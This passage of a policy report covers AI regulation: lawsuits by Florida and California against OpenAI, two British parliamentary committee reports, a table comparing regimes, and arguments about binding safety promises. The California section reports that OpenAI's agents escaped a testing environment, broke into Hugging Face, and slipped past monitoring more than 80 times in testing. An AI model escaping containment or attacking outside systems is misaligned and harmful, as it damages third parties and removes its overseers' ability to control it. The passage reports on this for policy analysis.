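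Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for deceptive practices, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By November, at least eight states had sued the company over harm from ChatGPT. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

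### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's agents in July. The agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisances. It doesn't cite SB 53, although breaking another law can also violate the unfair competition law.

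Bonta's argument depends partly on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened.

Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

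During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. The two counts may use different definitions, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid the rest.

But legal demands don't guarantee full answers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accused OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing the investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

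The case is mainly about models that OpenAI was still testing, so a win for the state wouldn't settle what a developer owes people after release. But it could establish that a developer's general assurances about safety have legal consequences, which would affect both kinds of promises.

### What two British committees found missing

Britain has no law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models, but it depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to regulate them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the House of Commons on November 18, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that developers will give access to new models before release, disclose incidents, or act when the institute disagrees with their safety assessments.

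The committee identified ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of compulsory incident reporting, and inadequate ways for people to get compensation or another remedy. It suggested that Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a set of enforceable digital rights. It acknowledged that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction.

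Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had looked more closely at remedies two months earlier. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), warned that some people harmed by AI would get no redress because no single body coordinates the many regulators involved. It also criticised developers' freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems.

Suppose an employer buys software that wrongly flags a worker for disciplinary action. The worker may complain to the employer, but the employer can't inspect or repair the model. The developer could do both, but its contract may make the employer responsible. New York City's law on hiring algorithms has a similar weakness.

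Neither committee can change the law. Their reports show what legislators think is missing, and the government has to decide whether to act.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Main duties after release | Deadline | Who picks and pays the checker | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | Can affected people bring a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow the published framework; report critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No audit required | Frameworks, model reports and, from 2027, anonymised incident reports | $1 million per violation | No |
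| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Follow the published framework; report critical incidents | 72 hours | No audit required | Frameworks and model reports | $1 million for a first violation | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Follow the published framework; report critical incidents; have a yearly audit | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent; audits from 2028 | The developer | Frameworks, model reports, audit summaries and redacted audit reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
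| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Keep assessing and reducing severe risks; report serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | The developer under the Code; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, in some cases | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not under the Act, but business customers can complain to the regulator |
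| White House Accord | Monitor models; have an internal team and an auditor check the controls | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | The developer | No publication promised | None | No |
| US consumer protection law | Don't deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | None | The regulator investigates | Court filings and orders | Depends on the law and the court | Not under the FTC Act, but under some state laws |

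The penalties and starting dates for the Illinois law come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

All these regimes are weakest in the last column. A garment workers' union in Bangladesh could take a brand to arbitration, but a person harmed by an AI model can't enforce any of the three state laws against its developer. People can sometimes sue under older laws, as Adam Raine's parents did. In the EU, a separate directive on defective products will let people claim for injuries or damage from faulty software without proving negligence, if the product went on sale after December 9, 2026.

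The American fines are small for the companies they cover. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. OpenAI put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, and for a company of that size the fine is 0.005% of annual revenue. The largest EU fine for the same company would be about $600 million.

A single $1 million penalty would give a developer little financial reason to delay a profitable model. A state could seek penalties for several violations, and the bad publicity and lost management time from a lawsuit can hurt a company more than the fine. Orders to change or withdraw the product are still likely to matter more, as threats to cut off power did for polluting plants in Gujarat.

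### Objections to binding promises

Opponents of state AI laws worry about cost and delay. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" (quoted in CGTN, 2026) and wants to clear away "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures. Companies in several states could also face different deadlines for the same incident.

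The current laws avoid much of this cost. Their main duties apply only to large developers, and the three states' requirements are similar enough that one framework could satisfy them all. A company could meet both deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Nobody knows yet what an Illinois audit will cost, but even $5 million would be only 1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to have one. A regulator holding up a release could cost more, but none of the three laws requires approval before a model goes on sale.

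Secrecy is a harder problem. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, so California keeps incident reports confidential and Illinois lets developers publish redacted audits. These exceptions are reasonable for technical details, but they could also hide failures that are merely embarrassing. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can't tell which kind of information was withheld.

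Regulators can keep technical details confidential and still publish the number of incidents, how long each company took to report them, and whether it fixed the causes. An auditor or inspector can read the full evidence in private. This works only if people trust the auditor or inspector, which is another reason not to let the company choose them.

The objection that applies most directly to California's approach is that companies may promise less once the law enforces their promises. A company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer loose wording when a precise promise could lead to a fine. The qualified wording on risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* may be an example. Less than two months after the law, SB 53, took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, chiefly competition, so the timing doesn't show that the law was the cause.

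A legislature can avoid this by setting minimum duties itself. The FDA specifies which safety study a drug company must do and sets a date for it. The EU's Code does something similar for serious incidents, although companies can choose not to sign. New York's new office may be able to do the same through its rules, for instance by requiring every large developer to publish how many incidents it found in the past year and how many it reported on time.
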